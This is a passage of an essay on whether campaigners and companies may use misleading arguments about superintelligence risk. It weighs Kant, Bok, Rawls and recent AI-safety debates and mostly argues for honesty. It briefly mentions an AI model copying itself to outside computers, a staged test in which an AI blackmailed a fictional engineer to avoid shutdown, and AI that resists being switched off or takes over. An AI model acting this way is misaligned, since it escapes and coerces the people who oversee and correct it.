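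A flawed argument works equally well for either side of a debate, whether or not that side is right. For example, the argument that experts were wrong about flight can be used to defend any technology that experts doubt. If both sides argue like this, the side with more money or better speakers will tend to win. Campaigners who want to restrain AI companies should be especially reluctant to encourage this, since the companies can spend far more on persuasion.

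Alexander concedes that people should use symmetric weapons when their opponents do, as long as they don't mistake this for a long-term solution. He would shoot Stalin, for example, if he came across him and happened to have a gun. This concession may not extend to answering bad arguments with bad arguments, because his examples of symmetric weapons were violence, rhetoric and emotional appeals, and a speaker can be moving without saying anything false. An advocate can match an opponent's passion and still point out the opponent's mistakes, but pointing them out is harder for an advocate who makes similar ones.

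Alexander also questioned the idea that most people are immune to facts. A well-known study had found that correcting people's false beliefs made them hold those beliefs more strongly, but another team found the opposite. The two teams then designed a larger study together and found that corrections generally did not backfire. When Alexander argued against Donald Trump on his blog in 2016, he noticed no sudden conversions, but some Trump supporters said he had shifted their views or made them less comfortable. He added that anyone who thinks half the population can't follow facts should worry about being in that half.

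The main problem with his approach is how long it takes. He expects honest debate to change minds slowly, often one person at a time, and admits that this is "too slow and uncertain for a world that needs more wisdom now". An advocate who accepts the AI Futures Project's November forecast thinks that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, which leaves little time to improve the quality of public debate.

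A short timeline also reduces the expected harm from exposure, because an advocate's reputation won't matter after a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 50% chance that superintelligence takes over before anyone could discover the deception. In the original example, the expected loss at a 30% chance of exposure would fall from 3.0 to 1.5, which is less than the expected benefit of using the flawed argument. This is probably the best consequentialist case for using a flawed argument.

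But if superintelligence is only a year away, the most important votes and negotiations will happen in that year. Opponents will check advocates' claims closely, and a scandal could wreck an agreement just before governments sign it. The argument also depends on the advocate being right about the timeline, which sceptics dispute. If superintelligence takes 20 years, advocates will spend most of that time without the trust they lost.

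### Cases where deception would pay

Some deceptions can be defended against all of these objections. Imagine a hotel porter who sees flames in the kitchen. The guests refuse to leave because last week's alarm was false, so he tells them the fire brigade has ordered everyone out, although he hasn't reached the brigade yet. The guests have only one decision to make and no time to check what he said. He has seen the fire himself, and if he were wrong, they would lose half an hour's sleep. When they learn the truth, most will probably thank him.

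Advocates of near-term superintelligence are rarely in the porter's position. They need governments to make many decisions over several years, such as ratifying a treaty, paying for inspections and staying in when a rival seems to be cheating. Critics also examine their claims in public. For example, titotal published a critique of AI 2027 within three months of the scenario's release. The evidence that superintelligence is near has become much stronger since then, but informed people still disagree about it, and nobody has seen a superintelligence as the porter has seen the fire.

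AI companies have a better chance of hiding a deception than campaigners. Mearsheimer notes that governments can mislead the public easily because they control secret intelligence, and a company similarly knows things about its unreleased models that outsiders can't check. But employees can resign and talk, and outside evaluators with the access Anthropic has promised could contradict the company's claims. A company also has a large financial interest in what the public believes about AI, so it has more reason than most to doubt its own estimate of p.

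An emergency inside a company would be more like the hotel fire. Suppose an engineer sees a model copying itself to outside computers, and the manager who can shut it down doesn't believe it's dangerous. The engineer could lie and say that the model has already attacked a hospital. But the engineer could also say, "It's copying itself out right now. Shut it down, and we can restart it tomorrow if I'm wrong." That is true and gives the manager a good reason to act. It would probably work about as well as the lie, which would make the manager less likely to believe the engineer the next time.

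## What does an advocate owe a sceptic, whatever the stakes?

Suppose the engineer does lie about the hospital, the manager shuts the model down, and everyone is safer for it. The manager can still complain, "That was my decision, and you made it for me." This complaint doesn't depend on how things turned out. Many philosophers think it is justified, because someone who knowingly uses a flawed argument manipulates the listener's reasoning when they could have offered sound reasons.

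Well-meaning doctors used to deceive patients. Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, cites a 1961 survey in which 90% of doctors said they would choose not to tell patients they had cancer. Some of them feared, without good evidence, that patients would kill themselves. Some patients may have been happier not knowing, but they lost the chance to decide how to spend the time they had left.

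### Kant on bad arguments for a good cause

Immanuel Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that nothing is less compatible with a good cause than deceit. Philosophers of his day offered proofs that God exists and that the soul is immortal, and many people thought the public good depended on these beliefs. Kant accepted both as matters of faith but was certain that nobody could prove them. He could see why a defender of religion might think it "even commendable" to use bad arguments rather than admit this to opponents. But he objected to hiding one's doubts or making a proof look conclusive while knowing that it isn't.

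Kant also thought the tactic would fail with students. He expected students who had been given only weak arguments for the approved view to meet newer arguments against it later, suspect that someone had taken advantage of their youth, and reject the whole lesson. McGuire's experiments are consistent with this prediction, since supportive arguments did little to protect a belief from attack.

An advocate might reply that Kant was writing about questions no evidence could settle, and that he said such disputes have no effect on practical interests, while a decision about whether to ban superintelligence affects everybody. But Kant made a broader objection in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). In his example, a man borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing he can't. Kant says the lender cannot possibly agree to this treatment. A sceptic who is shown a false chart is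 in the same position. She can agree to hear a one-sided speech, but she can't agree to be fooled by the chart, because it only fools people who don't know it is false.

Kant took his rule against lying too far when he concluded that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* (Brown and de Barra, 2023) notes that this conclusion has put many people off his theory. Most people would lie to the murderer because he wants the truth so that he can kill someone. That reason doesn't apply to a senator who asks for evidence about superintelligence.

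In practice, Kant also left himself some room to mislead. In 1794 the king of Prussia ordered him to stop writing about religion, and Kant promised to obey as the king's loyal subject. After the king died, Kant wrote about religion again and explained that he had chosen those words so that the promise would bind him only while the king lived. A rule against lying would not protect a sceptic from an advocate who paltered as Kant did, misleading through carefully chosen words.

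### Bok's test

In *Lying* (1978), the philosopher Sissela Bok starts from what everyone gains from honesty. Fullinwider explains in *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life* that people could learn almost nothing if they couldn't trust what others told them, and that a lie works only because most people tell the truth. Liars are therefore free riders who benefit from other people's honesty without being honest themselves. By this reasoning, a campaigner who shows a false chart wrongs both the audience and everyone who makes honest charts.

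Bok thinks there is a strong presumption against lying, which good enough reasons can overcome. She thinks someone tempted to lie should look for truthful alternatives, consider what the lie would do to the people involved and to honesty in general, and ask whether reasonable people would accept the justification. Liars find their own excuses too convincing, so she wants them to ask real people where they can, including people with different allegiances.

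One of her examples is a recruiter who made up rumours about job candidates, such as that a candidate didn't get along with colleagues, to see how referees would react. The recruiter was proud of this method, but apparently never imagined losing a promotion because of such a rumour.

The hotel porter's lie would probably pass Bok's test. To apply the test to superintelligence, a campaigner could ask a few sceptics, "If the danger turned out to be real, would you mind that I had convinced you with a chart I knew was wrong?" Most would surely say yes. The campaigner might object that anyone who understood the danger would say no, but that means consulting only people who already agree. The test is weaker when there is no time to ask anyone, because Bok then tells people to imagine what others would say, and someone who wants to lie may imagine them as more forgiving than they are.

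### Consent to a policy

When a senator acts on a false argument, the deception affects millions of people the senator represents. The American philosopher John Rawls thought political power is legitimate only if citizens can sincerely offer one another reasons for how they use it. *Public Deliberation, Public Reason, and Concern for Truth* (2025) describes such a democracy as one in which people vote their "sincere and informed judgments" about the common good. The political scientist Michael Neblo argues in *Motive Matters* that insincerity is a grave threat to Rawls's account of legitimacy.

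Suppose a campaigner lies to Congress, saying that an AI model has already tried to build a biological weapon, and Congress responds by banning the training of larger models for five years. The campaigner's real reason for concern was a forecast, and if members had heard it, they might have preferred inspections or a one-year ban. A patient is in a similar position if her surgeon is worried about a weak artery but tells her she has a tumour, because tumours frighten people more. She may well need the operation, but she hasn't given informed consent to it.

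Voters and legislators are always misinformed about something, and nobody thinks this makes every law void. The ban would still be law until Congress repealed it. But being deliberately misled is different from making a mistake. WWURA's *Lying*, a review of Bok's book, describes a lie as a "power play" that takes away people's ability to make a knowledgeable choice. If AI companies are also misleading Congress, a campaigner who misleads it too doesn't restore its members' ability to make that choice.

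### When disaster overrides the duty

Many philosophers who believe in a duty not to deceive think a bad enough disaster overrides it, a view called threshold deontology. Michael Walzer defended a similar idea about war in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He thought Britain could justify bombing German cities while a Nazi victory seemed close and Britain had no other way to fight back, but not later, when it had alternatives.

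Human extinction would pass any sensible threshold, so this view could justify knowingly using a flawed argument. It is harder to decide whether a small chance of preventing extinction is enough. Suppose a misleading speech has a one in 1,000 chance of getting a law passed, and the law would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The speech then has a one in 100,000 chance of saving eight billion people, so it saves 80,000 lives on average.

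If 80,000 expected lives are enough to override the duty, almost anything a campaigner against extinction does will qualify, so the duty no longer binds these campaigners. They are back to weighing consequences, with all the problems that brings. A threshold deontologist can avoid this by counting only disasters that the deception itself would probably prevent. This would still permit the porter's lie, but almost never a deceptive speech about superintelligence.

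An emergency also ends, and the porter can tell the guests the truth once they are safe in the car park. An advocate who hasn't corrected a false claim after a year can't use lack of time as an excuse.

### Can advocates argue like lawyers?

A defence lawyer may argue for a client without believing the client is innocent, and may make arguments the lawyer privately considers weak. Grover (2022), summarising Bok's book, notes that deception is often taken for granted in law and medicine. Campaigners and company lobbyists might claim the same freedom.

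Lawyers have less freedom in how they argue than it may seem. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid them to make false statements of fact to a court or to offer evidence they know to be false. At trial, they may not give a personal opinion on whether their client's cause is just. The court also knows that each lawyer is arguing for one side, and it hears the other side as well.

A known lobbyist can reasonably present one side at a hearing where critics also speak. The lobbyist could even use an argument they find weak, provided that every step is visible and opponents can attack it, but not a chart with invented data. A forecaster who appears as an independent expert does not have the same freedom, because the audience is relying on the forecaster's own judgement. Nor does an advocate who meets an official alone, because no opponent is there to point out the flaw.

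### Scientists who shade the truth

In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), the philosopher Stephen John goes further and denies that scientists have any basic duty to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. His main example is climate science, where the speaker is often an institution reporting a consensus. As Figdor explains in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication* (2023), John thinks the public can learn from such reports by assuming that the institution works well enough for its claims to meet scientific standards, and that claims meeting those standards deserve belief.

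On this view, the spokesperson's private opinions don't matter much, so a scientist who disagrees with a panel's conclusion can properly announce it on the panel's behalf. John also thinks openness can do harm, because many people have an idealised picture of science. In 2009 the publication of climate scientists' private emails caused a scandal, partly because of phrases such as "hide the decline". According to Moore, the emails contained nothing like fraud, and most of the controversy came from people who misunderstood how scientists talk among themselves. *Epistemic Trust in Scientific Experts* (2024), which argues against John, says he also worried about "merchants of doubt", who exploit such misunderstandings.

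John's most controversial claim is that a scientific institution may give a figure more precise than the evidence allows if an honest range would keep policymakers from acting. The figure would "well-lead" people, meaning it would guide them to a true belief through a statement that is not strictly honest.

An AI company's spokesperson could use part of this argument. She may announce the company's forecast even if her own is ten years later, as long as she presents it as the company's. But John's scientists shade the truth to win acceptance for conclusions that have already met the standards of their field. No institution has established when superintelligence will arrive, and well-informed forecasters still disagree. An advocate who supports a personal conviction with a false chart is closer to "wishful speaking", which John forbids. By this he means, roughly, saying what one would like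 people to believe instead of what the evidence supports.

Moore adds that well-leading fails if the speaker admits to it, and works only on people who already trust the speaker. Sceptics often lack that trust. He compares it with behaviour Dani Rodrik describes among his fellow economists, who argue in seminars about the drawbacks of trade agreements but hide their doubts from the public to avoid giving "ammunition to the barbarians". Kelsall also rejects John's position in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*.

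Moore thinks John overlooks that people usually judge experts through others they trust. During the AIDS epidemic, for example, activists learned enough about clinical trials to challenge how researchers ran them, and many people affected by the disease relied on the activists' judgement. Such go-betweens can protect the public from misunderstanding raw evidence, but only if experts let the go-betweens see it.

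### Borrowed premises

A sceptic may not accept the premises of an advocate's own argument. Rawls considered this problem among citizens with different religions and philosophies. In a 1997 essay, he allowed "conjecture", in which a speaker reasons from what they take to be another person's beliefs to show that those beliefs are compatible with fair political principles. He required speakers to be sincere and not manipulative, to explain what they are doing, and to say that they don't hold the premises themselves.

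Suppose a senator thinks that AI companies lie about everything. A campaigner thinks they are mostly truthful but wants a law requiring outside safety tests, because even truthful companies make mistakes. The campaigner could hide the disagreement by saying, "These companies lie about everything, so we need outside tests," or admit it by saying, "I trust these companies more than you do. But if you're right about them, you should want outside tests even more than I do."

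Both versions support the same law, but the hidden one misleads the senator about what the campaigner believes. She may treat that supposed belief as fresh evidence that the companies lie, and then vote against a sensible agreement with them. In the open version, the campaigner claims only that the senator's premise supports the law, and believes that it does. The senator can check that reasoning and ask why the campaigner trusts the companies. If they turn out to be truthful, she will know that she has lost her own reason for the law and should consider the campaigner's.

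An advocate who argues from a sceptic's premise, and openly says they don't share it, is therefore not knowingly using a flawed argument, even if the premise is false. Robert Cooper, the director of DARPA, could have told Congress in 1983, "I don't think Japan is ahead of us, but if you do, this research is worth paying for." He might have got less money, because he persuaded Congress partly by seeming to share its fears.

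The legal scholar Micah Schwartzman, who develops Rawls's idea of conjecture, responds to the objections that it is insincere, that it is a form of cultural imperialism, and that outsiders lack the authority to interpret other people's beliefs. The last objection could apply to an atheist campaigner who tells a congregation that superintelligence is a new Tower of Babel, since the campaigner may have misunderstood the story. If the campaigner admits to being an outsider, the congregation is at least more likely to check the interpretation and correct it.

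Admitting that a premise is borrowed doesn't always make the argument fair. The senator may also believe that outside testers would leak secrets to China. A campaigner who knows this and keeps changing the subject is using only the belief that helps the campaign. If a campaigner has good evidence that the senator's premise is false and dangerous, saying "I don't share that view" is not enough. A campaigner who knows that no rival is close to superintelligence should say so to a senator who wants to race one, even if her fear would help to pass the campaigner's bill.

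### Informing and steering

Jessica Taylor, who wrote "The AI Timelines Scam", described a related temptation in *Dialogue on Appeals to Consequences* (2019). In it, a charity that saves puppies from drowning claims to have rescued 2,170 in a year, at $553 each. Carter talks to former employees and calculates that it rescued only 138, at about $8,700 each. Quinn says that Carter shouldn't mention this even if it is true, because the charity is a good one and criticism will reduce donations, so more puppies will drown.

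Carter replies that this is circular, because how much harm the criticism does depends on how good the charity is, which is what the figures are meant to measure. Advocates can make the same mistake by refusing to admit an error in a forecast because doing so would hurt their cause, when the error might be a reason to think less of the cause.

Taylor doesn't expect people to ignore consequences. Carter accepts that individuals can keep some true things to themselves, and that communities can adopt rules, such as privacy rules, because of their effects. Jeff Kaufman, who expanded his reply into the essay *Appeals to Consequences* (2019), objected that the charity example is too easy because exposing the charity so obviously does good. He imagined a researcher whose small study links a new vaccine to autism. He thought the researcher should tell regulators and other scientists, but that going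 straight to the newspapers could cause a needless scare. Taylor answered that the researcher should first consider whether the study might be right.

In a related exchange on LessWrong, one writer distinguished informing people from steering them. Informing means giving people evidence they can combine with what they already know, even if they end up disagreeing, while steering means choosing the conclusion first and then saying whatever gets them there. The writer described steering as marketing, because the same method would work just as well for selling Coke. The writer also asked, as if the idea were absurd, whether anyone planned to make AI safe by lobbying Congress, and in 2024 another participant replied that this was now part of the plan.

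Even speakers who want to inform have to adapt to their audience and leave things out. Another participant in the exchange offered a useful test. A speaker may omit or reword a point because people would misunderstand it, but it is much harder to defend doing so because they would understand it correctly and like the speaker's policy less. By this test, an advocate talking to a senator can leave out the mathematics of time horizons, but can't hide that the result depends on a guess.

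### "Would you tell me if you were misleading me?"

Eliezer Yudkowsky would lie to the Gestapo about Jews hiding in his attic, so he can't promise never to lie. In *Meta-Honesty* (2018) he proposed promising instead to be at least as honest as an unusually honest person, and to tell the truth about when one would lie if anyone asks. He stressed that this code is "not an escape hatch", and that people who follow it should be willing to defend every exception in public, even to someone who has never heard of it.

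A sceptic could use the code to ask an advocate, "Would you give me an argument you knew was flawed if you thought it might prevent extinction?" An advocate who says yes has warned the sceptic to check everything, while one who says no but would do it anyway has broken the most important part of the code. The question must stay hypothetical, because Yudkowsky doesn't want people to use the code to extract secrets. An employee of an AI company could answer the question and still refuse to discuss an unreleased model.

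Yudkowsky worried that the idea was too subtle and that people would take it as permission to lie as long as they admitted it when asked. He also described the simpler rule of never saying anything literally false, which he mostly follows. Zack Davis replied in *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* (2019) that language is too ambiguous for this rule to offer much protection. The experiments on paltering also suggest this.

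One person who tried the code published *Reflections on 4 years of meta-honesty* in 2025. They had given up habitual small lies, such as invented excuses for being late, and had become more honest with themselves. But the policy had clearly made someone take them more seriously only about four times, and they valued all its practical benefits at less than $1,000. Almost nobody had seriously asked them when they would lie. They recommended being very honest, but didn't recommend meta-honesty for most people.

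The author also found that people rarely doubted the author's honesty. They were more often unsure whether the author was competent or well informed. Advocates of near-term superintelligence may have the same problem, since a sceptic can be sure a forecaster is sincere and still think the forecast is wrong. Promising to be honest won't change that sceptic's mind, but explaining how the forecast works might.

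### Four hard cases

In these invented examples, the honest version is about as long as the misleading one. Speakers often say that they had no room for the whole truth, but that excuse would not apply here.

| Case | Misleading version | Honest version |
|---|---|---|
| A thirty-second television answer | "Superintelligence will be here by 2028. The people building it say so, and all the evidence points the same way. Once it arrives, we may never get control back. Congress has one chance to stop this, and that chance is now." | "Nobody knows when. My own guess is even odds by the end of 2030, though it could take decades. But I see a three in ten chance by the end of 2028, and we may never get control back. I want Congress to act now." |
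| The note introducing a fictional scenario | "This is what the next three years will look like, based on detailed research and the latest data." | "This is one way the next three years could go. We expect events to move more slowly." |
| A report of a staged laboratory demonstration | "An AI blackmailed an engineer to stop him from shutting it down." | "In a test designed to tempt it, an AI blackmailed a fictional engineer." |
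| An analogy that the speaker thinks imperfect | "Gorillas can't control humans, and we won't be able to control superintelligence, for exactly the same reason." | "Gorillas can't control humans. We at least get to design superintelligence, but I doubt that will be enough." |

At 150 words a minute, either television answer takes less than 20 seconds. The honest answer still leaves out nearly everything, including what superintelligence is and why it might be dangerous. This simplification is acceptable because a viewer who learned the rest would not feel the speaker had misstated the odds.

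An advocate can round 30.4% to "three in ten" without losing anything important, but turning "three in ten" into "will" changes the claim. Brown and de Barra describe less obvious distortions in public health advice that advocates could easily copy. Britain's health service says that exercise lowers the risk of early death by "up to 30%", which gives only the most favourable figure. Similarly, "as soon as 2027" gives only the earliest date in a forecast. A 25% cut in deaths from breast cancer sounds far more impressive than one woman saved in 1,000, though both describe the same result of screening. An AI company could likewise boast that a new model "halves serious errors" when the rate has fallen from two in 10,000 to one in 10,000.

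A fictional scenario is not deceptive in itself, but an author who presents one as a forecast is making a claim about the real world, so honesty matters most in the introduction. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the whole story has about an 11% chance of coming true. The author should state this prominently in the introduction, because few readers will see it in a footnote.

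A staged demonstration can also be good evidence. Car makers' crash tests mislead nobody because everyone knows the crashes are deliberate. But most people who hear that an AI blackmailed an engineer will assume it happened in an ordinary office. The speaker should say that researchers set up the situation and, if the blackmail happened in only three of 100 attempts, give that rate. A company can mislead people in the opposite direction by saying "It was only a test" when it knows that customers put the model in similar situations every day.

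Every analogy is imperfect, and a speaker doesn't have to list irrelevant differences, such as the fact that gorillas eat leaves. But gorillas did not design humans, and that difference bears directly on whether people could control superintelligence. A speaker who has noticed this difference and still says "for exactly the same reason" is hiding a known flaw. So is an executive who reassures an audience that people were once afraid of electricity too, while privately worrying that superintelligence might resist being switched off.

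## Is it dishonest to understate the danger or leave out one's real reasons?

Advocates are also tempted to say too little. Some people who expect superintelligence to cause a catastrophe hide how worried they are so that officials will take them seriously. They can do this without saying anything false. For example, a campaigner who thinks AI will probably kill everyone might tell a senator only that it could help terrorists build weapons.

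A campaigner who understates the danger gives the senator a false idea of what the campaigner thinks, and the senator may choose the wrong policy as a result. This is true even though understatement seems more innocent than exaggeration, because it sounds modest and frightens nobody.

### "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy"

In October 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, two founders of the AI company Conjecture, attacked this habit in an essay called *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They wrote that too many people worried about AI had described the following reasoning to them:

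1. It would be great if progress towards AGI stopped, but that is not feasible.
2. So I will argue for something feasible, even if it isn't ideal.
3. If I say anything too extreme, people will take me less seriously on the feasible things.
4. So I will be tactical in what I say, while avoiding outright lies.

Leahy and Alfour argued that anyone who hides a belief in a way that predictably gives other people a false one is lying, whatever the intention. Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, in which an AI company promises stricter safeguards, or a pause, once its models reach certain levels of ability. They claimed that many people praised these policies loudly while privately believing that a saner world would already have stopped. Others then told Leahy and Alfour that they were in a small minority and that there was an acceptable way to carry on. Each person who kept quiet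 also made it harder for the next one to speak.

On the traditional definition of lying, the people Leahy and Alfour criticised weren't lying, because they believed what they said. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the essay made this objection and suggested "mislead" instead. Another reader said that he takes a weekly iron supplement, and that people will assume he doesn't take one unless he tells them. On their definition, he would be lying to nearly everyone he meets. Silence is deceptive only when the listener could reasonably expect to be told. Nobody expects a stranger to mention his supplements, but a senator who asks an expert what worries them about AI does expect to hear the main worry.

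Campaigning for a second-best policy is also honest, as long as the campaigner doesn't deny preferring another. The same forum commenter compared it to wanting a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigning for $15 because $15 might pass.

Some people accused of hiding a belief may not have held it. One commenter put the risk of catastrophe at roughly 35%, but thought that good scaling policies enforced by a regulator could cut it to below 5%. The commenter also doubted that a pause in training bigger models would help much if chips and algorithms kept improving. Someone with these views can praise scaling policies without concealing anything.

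Leahy and Alfour accused Paul Christiano of "the loudest silence". He replied that he had never hidden his views. He often said that the risk would be lower if people could agree to build AI later and more slowly, though he usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult. One of his colleagues objected that nobody should accuse others of bad faith without strong evidence, because people can't learn anything from someone if they treat everything that person says as a calculated move. Leahy and Alfour's evidence was mostly private conversations with people they didn't name, so readers couldn't check it.

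Another colleague complained about an anonymous campaign called Control AI. It had hired a truck to circle Parliament Square in London, showing a video of Christiano and a slogan against responsible scaling. Its website later named a director who also worked at Conjecture. Campaigning anonymously isn't lying, but viewers would probably have wanted to know who was running the campaign.

The commenter Eli Tyre agreed with most of the essay but described the problem more carefully. After talking to people who worked on AI policy, Tyre thought many of them said true things but left out others that would hurt their credibility. They argued for regulation on the grounds that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, which they did fear, but didn't mention the risk of AI taking over. Tyre would call it a lie if someone asked them directly about a takeover and they described the risk as smaller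 than they believed.

Readers applied this standard to a Senate hearing at which Gary Peters asked three experts about apocalyptic risks from AI and when they might arise. Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, said he didn't know and talked about how hard it was to tell whether AGI was near. Some readers thought he had dodged the question. Another, who watched the recording, thought he had taken it as a question about timing. None of them knew what he privately believed, so they couldn't show that he had lied. But Tyre suggested he could have been both cautious and clear by saying that forecasting is very difficult and the probability is unknown, but the concerns are credible.

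People who understate the danger can also be found out later. One commenter imagined an AI causing a disaster on the scale of the September 11 attacks, and experts then saying they had seen it coming. The government would first ask why they hadn't said so.

### Does speaking plainly cost influence?

Leahy and Alfour warned that advocates who became honest would lose influence at first. Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, argued that many wouldn't. He described a dinner with an elected official at which he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest warning they gave was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that there were much bigger worries, such as superintelligence wiping out humanity, and thought this could begin within three years.

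His other evidence came from the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is as blunt as its title. Before publication, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky asked seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. But few of the celebrities they cold-emailed replied, and most people working in AI declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately but would not do so publicly.

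The dinner shows that the guests had misjudged one official, but the official was already worried, so it isn't evidence that speaking plainly changes minds. The endorsements are better evidence because some came from people who had been sceptical, though a person can admire a book without supporting the policies it recommends. The members of Congress were also hiding their views, perhaps for the same reasons as the advocates.

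Soares also discussed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports, among other things. He had advised the people writing it to say openly that AI threatened human extinction. After the governor vetoed the bill, a friend who had helped write it concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, but Soares thought it had been too timid. He noted that politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance were treating AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry, and argued that people find it "fishy" when somebody who fears extinction asks for annual paperwork. He acknowledged that either explanation could account for the veto.

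Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thought a tougher bill would have been easier to attack and less likely to pass. He also thought officials had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved, and that advocates' courage had contributed little. Soares recalled expecting his version to be less likely to pass but better for public debate, though he admitted this might be hindsight. His friend added that even if bluntness worked in 2025, it might not have in 2023.

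They were mostly disagreeing about tactics. Soares's advice is easier to defend as a standard of honesty, because he asks speakers to name what they think is the central problem, however politely. He objects when people who think the danger is substantial call it an unlikely "tail risk", or say it deserves attention "even if you think the chance of it happening is very small". Both phrases make speakers sound less worried than they are. Another participant added that people have learned to ignore appeals to tiny chances of enormous disasters, so the second phrase may also fail to persuade.

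Speakers can disagree with Soares and still be honest. One participant, who put the risk nearer 25%, said he didn't simply call for AI development to stop because he thought some ways of stopping would make matters much worse. He compared simply calling for a stop to Iranians demanding the end of the Shah's regime without knowing what would replace it. If he told a senator that the risk was serious but that he opposed a ban, he would be stating his real view.

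### Leading with a lesser concern

Newcomers have often complained that the most extreme scenarios put them off. In 2022 a newcomer to the effective altruism movement described looking up the dangers of AI and finding that the first results were about an AI that turns the world into paperclips and one that rapidly makes itself superintelligent. He thought they were so silly that he stopped reading. He later reconsidered because of a different essay, which left out tiny self-replicating machines, runaway self-improvement and superhuman persuasion. It argued only from abilities that people already expect of computers, such as speed, memory and skill at planning. Its author explained that an argument's premises have to be more plausible than its conclusion.

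Advocates can leave out their stranger premises and still be completely honest. If they think that speed, memory and planning are enough to make AI dangerous, they can argue from those alone, and the listener loses nothing by not hearing about paperclip maximisers. It would be dishonest if they privately thought the argument failed without the stranger premises.

Other campaigners want to start with different dangers. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in 2026, argues for building a coalition around jobs, children, surveillance and data centres. A protest against the AI race in San Francisco that March drew at most a couple of hundred people. In a 2025 poll, every demographic group ranked extinction last among its concerns about AI. A group of political committees funded by AI investors and executives had reported raising more than $75 million. Alex McCoy, an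 organiser at the campaign group Humans First, argued that AI safety can't match that money unless it joins with groups that already have power.

John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, told Transformer that extinction was his primary concern but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". The commentator Anton Leicht objected that a movement that campaigned on everything would eventually drop extinction, because the policies that draw crowds, such as bans on new data centres, don't necessarily make good law. He also feared that a badly run popular movement would waste the field's reputation for expertise.

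Leading with a lesser concern is honest if the speaker really holds it and doesn't deny or understate the larger one. McCoy seems to meet the first condition, since he thinks lost jobs and extinction both result from a few unaccountable billionaires having too much power. A parent who fears both chatbots and extinction can speak about chatbots at a school meeting. The other parents came to discuss their children and can judge what she says about chatbots without knowing her opinion of superintelligence.

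Campaigning on a lesser concern becomes dishonest when the speaker doesn't care about it or claims that it is the whole reason for the campaign. For example, a campaigner is being dishonest if they tell a union that AI will put its members out of work while privately thinking that fears about jobs are baseless, or if they say "This is only about protecting children" when the campaign is mainly about extinction.

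Cases in which nobody asks for the campaigner's real reasons are harder to judge. A useful test is whether the campaigner would be satisfied if the problem they raised were solved. Suppose a senator hears only about biological weapons and proposes that companies screen every order for synthetic DNA. That might stop a terrorist, but it would do very little about an AI that takes over by other means. If the campaigner would then ask for limits on training AI, they should have given the senator the real reason at the start. Similarly, residents who join a campaign against a data centre because of the noise may be content if the company builds it 50 miles away, and feel used when the campaign carries on.

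Advocates can mention the larger concern without letting it take over the meeting. Soares suggests telling a senator what one believes, adding that the senator needn't agree, and offering to work together where their interests overlap. Sherman has already told a journalist that he cares most about extinction, and he could say the same to the people he recruits in one sentence.

### How true reports can mislead

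Leaving something out does the most damage when the audience doesn't know the speaker is doing it. Zack Davis (2019) showed this in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* with a biased coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, both equally likely at first. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads.

What a listener should believe depends on how the reporter chose those flips. If she decided before flipping to report the fourth, sixth and ninth results, whatever they were, the listener knows only that those three landed heads. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, so the odds are 2³ to 1, or 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. But if she reports every head and never mentions tails, the other seven flips must have been tails. Each tail halves the odds, so they are 2³ to 2⁷, or 1 to 16, a probability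 of 6%.

The reporter says the same true words in both cases. A listener who knows which rule she is following can work out the right answer, but one who mistakes the second rule for the first will be 89% sure of something that is probably false. With enough flips, the reporter could make a trusting listener believe almost anything, because even a coin that lands heads 99% of the time will produce about 100 tails in 10,000 flips.

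Experts can mislead in the same way by leaving things out. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that an expert fears human extinction, and the expert then gives a talk on the dangers of AI without mentioning it. Assume for simplicity that experts without this fear never bring it up. If experts who have the fear mention it 90% of the time, the official should lower the estimate to 9% (0.05/0.55). If they mention it only 10% of the time, because they worry about sounding strange, the estimate should fall only to 47% (0.45/0.95). An official who doesn't know that experts censor themselves will settle on 9% when the estimate should be 47%. This may be why Leahy and Alfour were told that almost nobody agreed with them.

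Davis blamed social pressure as well as dishonest people. He imagined a town with a dominant party, the Greens, whose members punish anyone who reports more than one fact helpful to their opponents for every three helpful to the Greens. Three of the nine facts that matter to a decision help the opponents. Davis scored the town's discussion by how evenly it covered all nine, with a maximum of 3.17. The score was 2.58 if everyone suppressed those three facts, but 3.03 if each honest person risked mentioning one of them, because different people chose different facts. Davis warned that he had made up the assumptions.

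Cautious experts can take some comfort from the model, because a group of them can tell the public nearly everything even if each says little that is unwelcome. But this works only if they don't all leave out the same thing, and experts who want to sound respectable are likely to all leave out the risk of extinction.

Davis recommends telling people how one chose what to report. He called blatant cherry-picking "the best kind", because listeners can allow for it. Soares was open in this way when he said who had turned down his book as well as who had praised it. An expert could begin a talk by saying, "I have bigger worries than these, but today I'll stick to the ones we can act on this year." An official who wanted to know more could then ask.

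### When the details are dangerous

Some advocates have a better reason for leaving things out, which is that the details could be dangerous. Michael Nielsen (2023) called this a persuasion paradox in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*. The most direct way to prove that AI could cause extinction is to describe, step by step, how it would happen, but a description good enough to convince a sceptic might also help somebody do it. Instructions for a cheap antimatter bomb, for example, would be a far better argument than the remark that a superintelligence might invent one. An investor had complained to Nielsen that people who predict doom never explain convincingly how it would come about. Nielsen sympathised, but thought they should stay vague.

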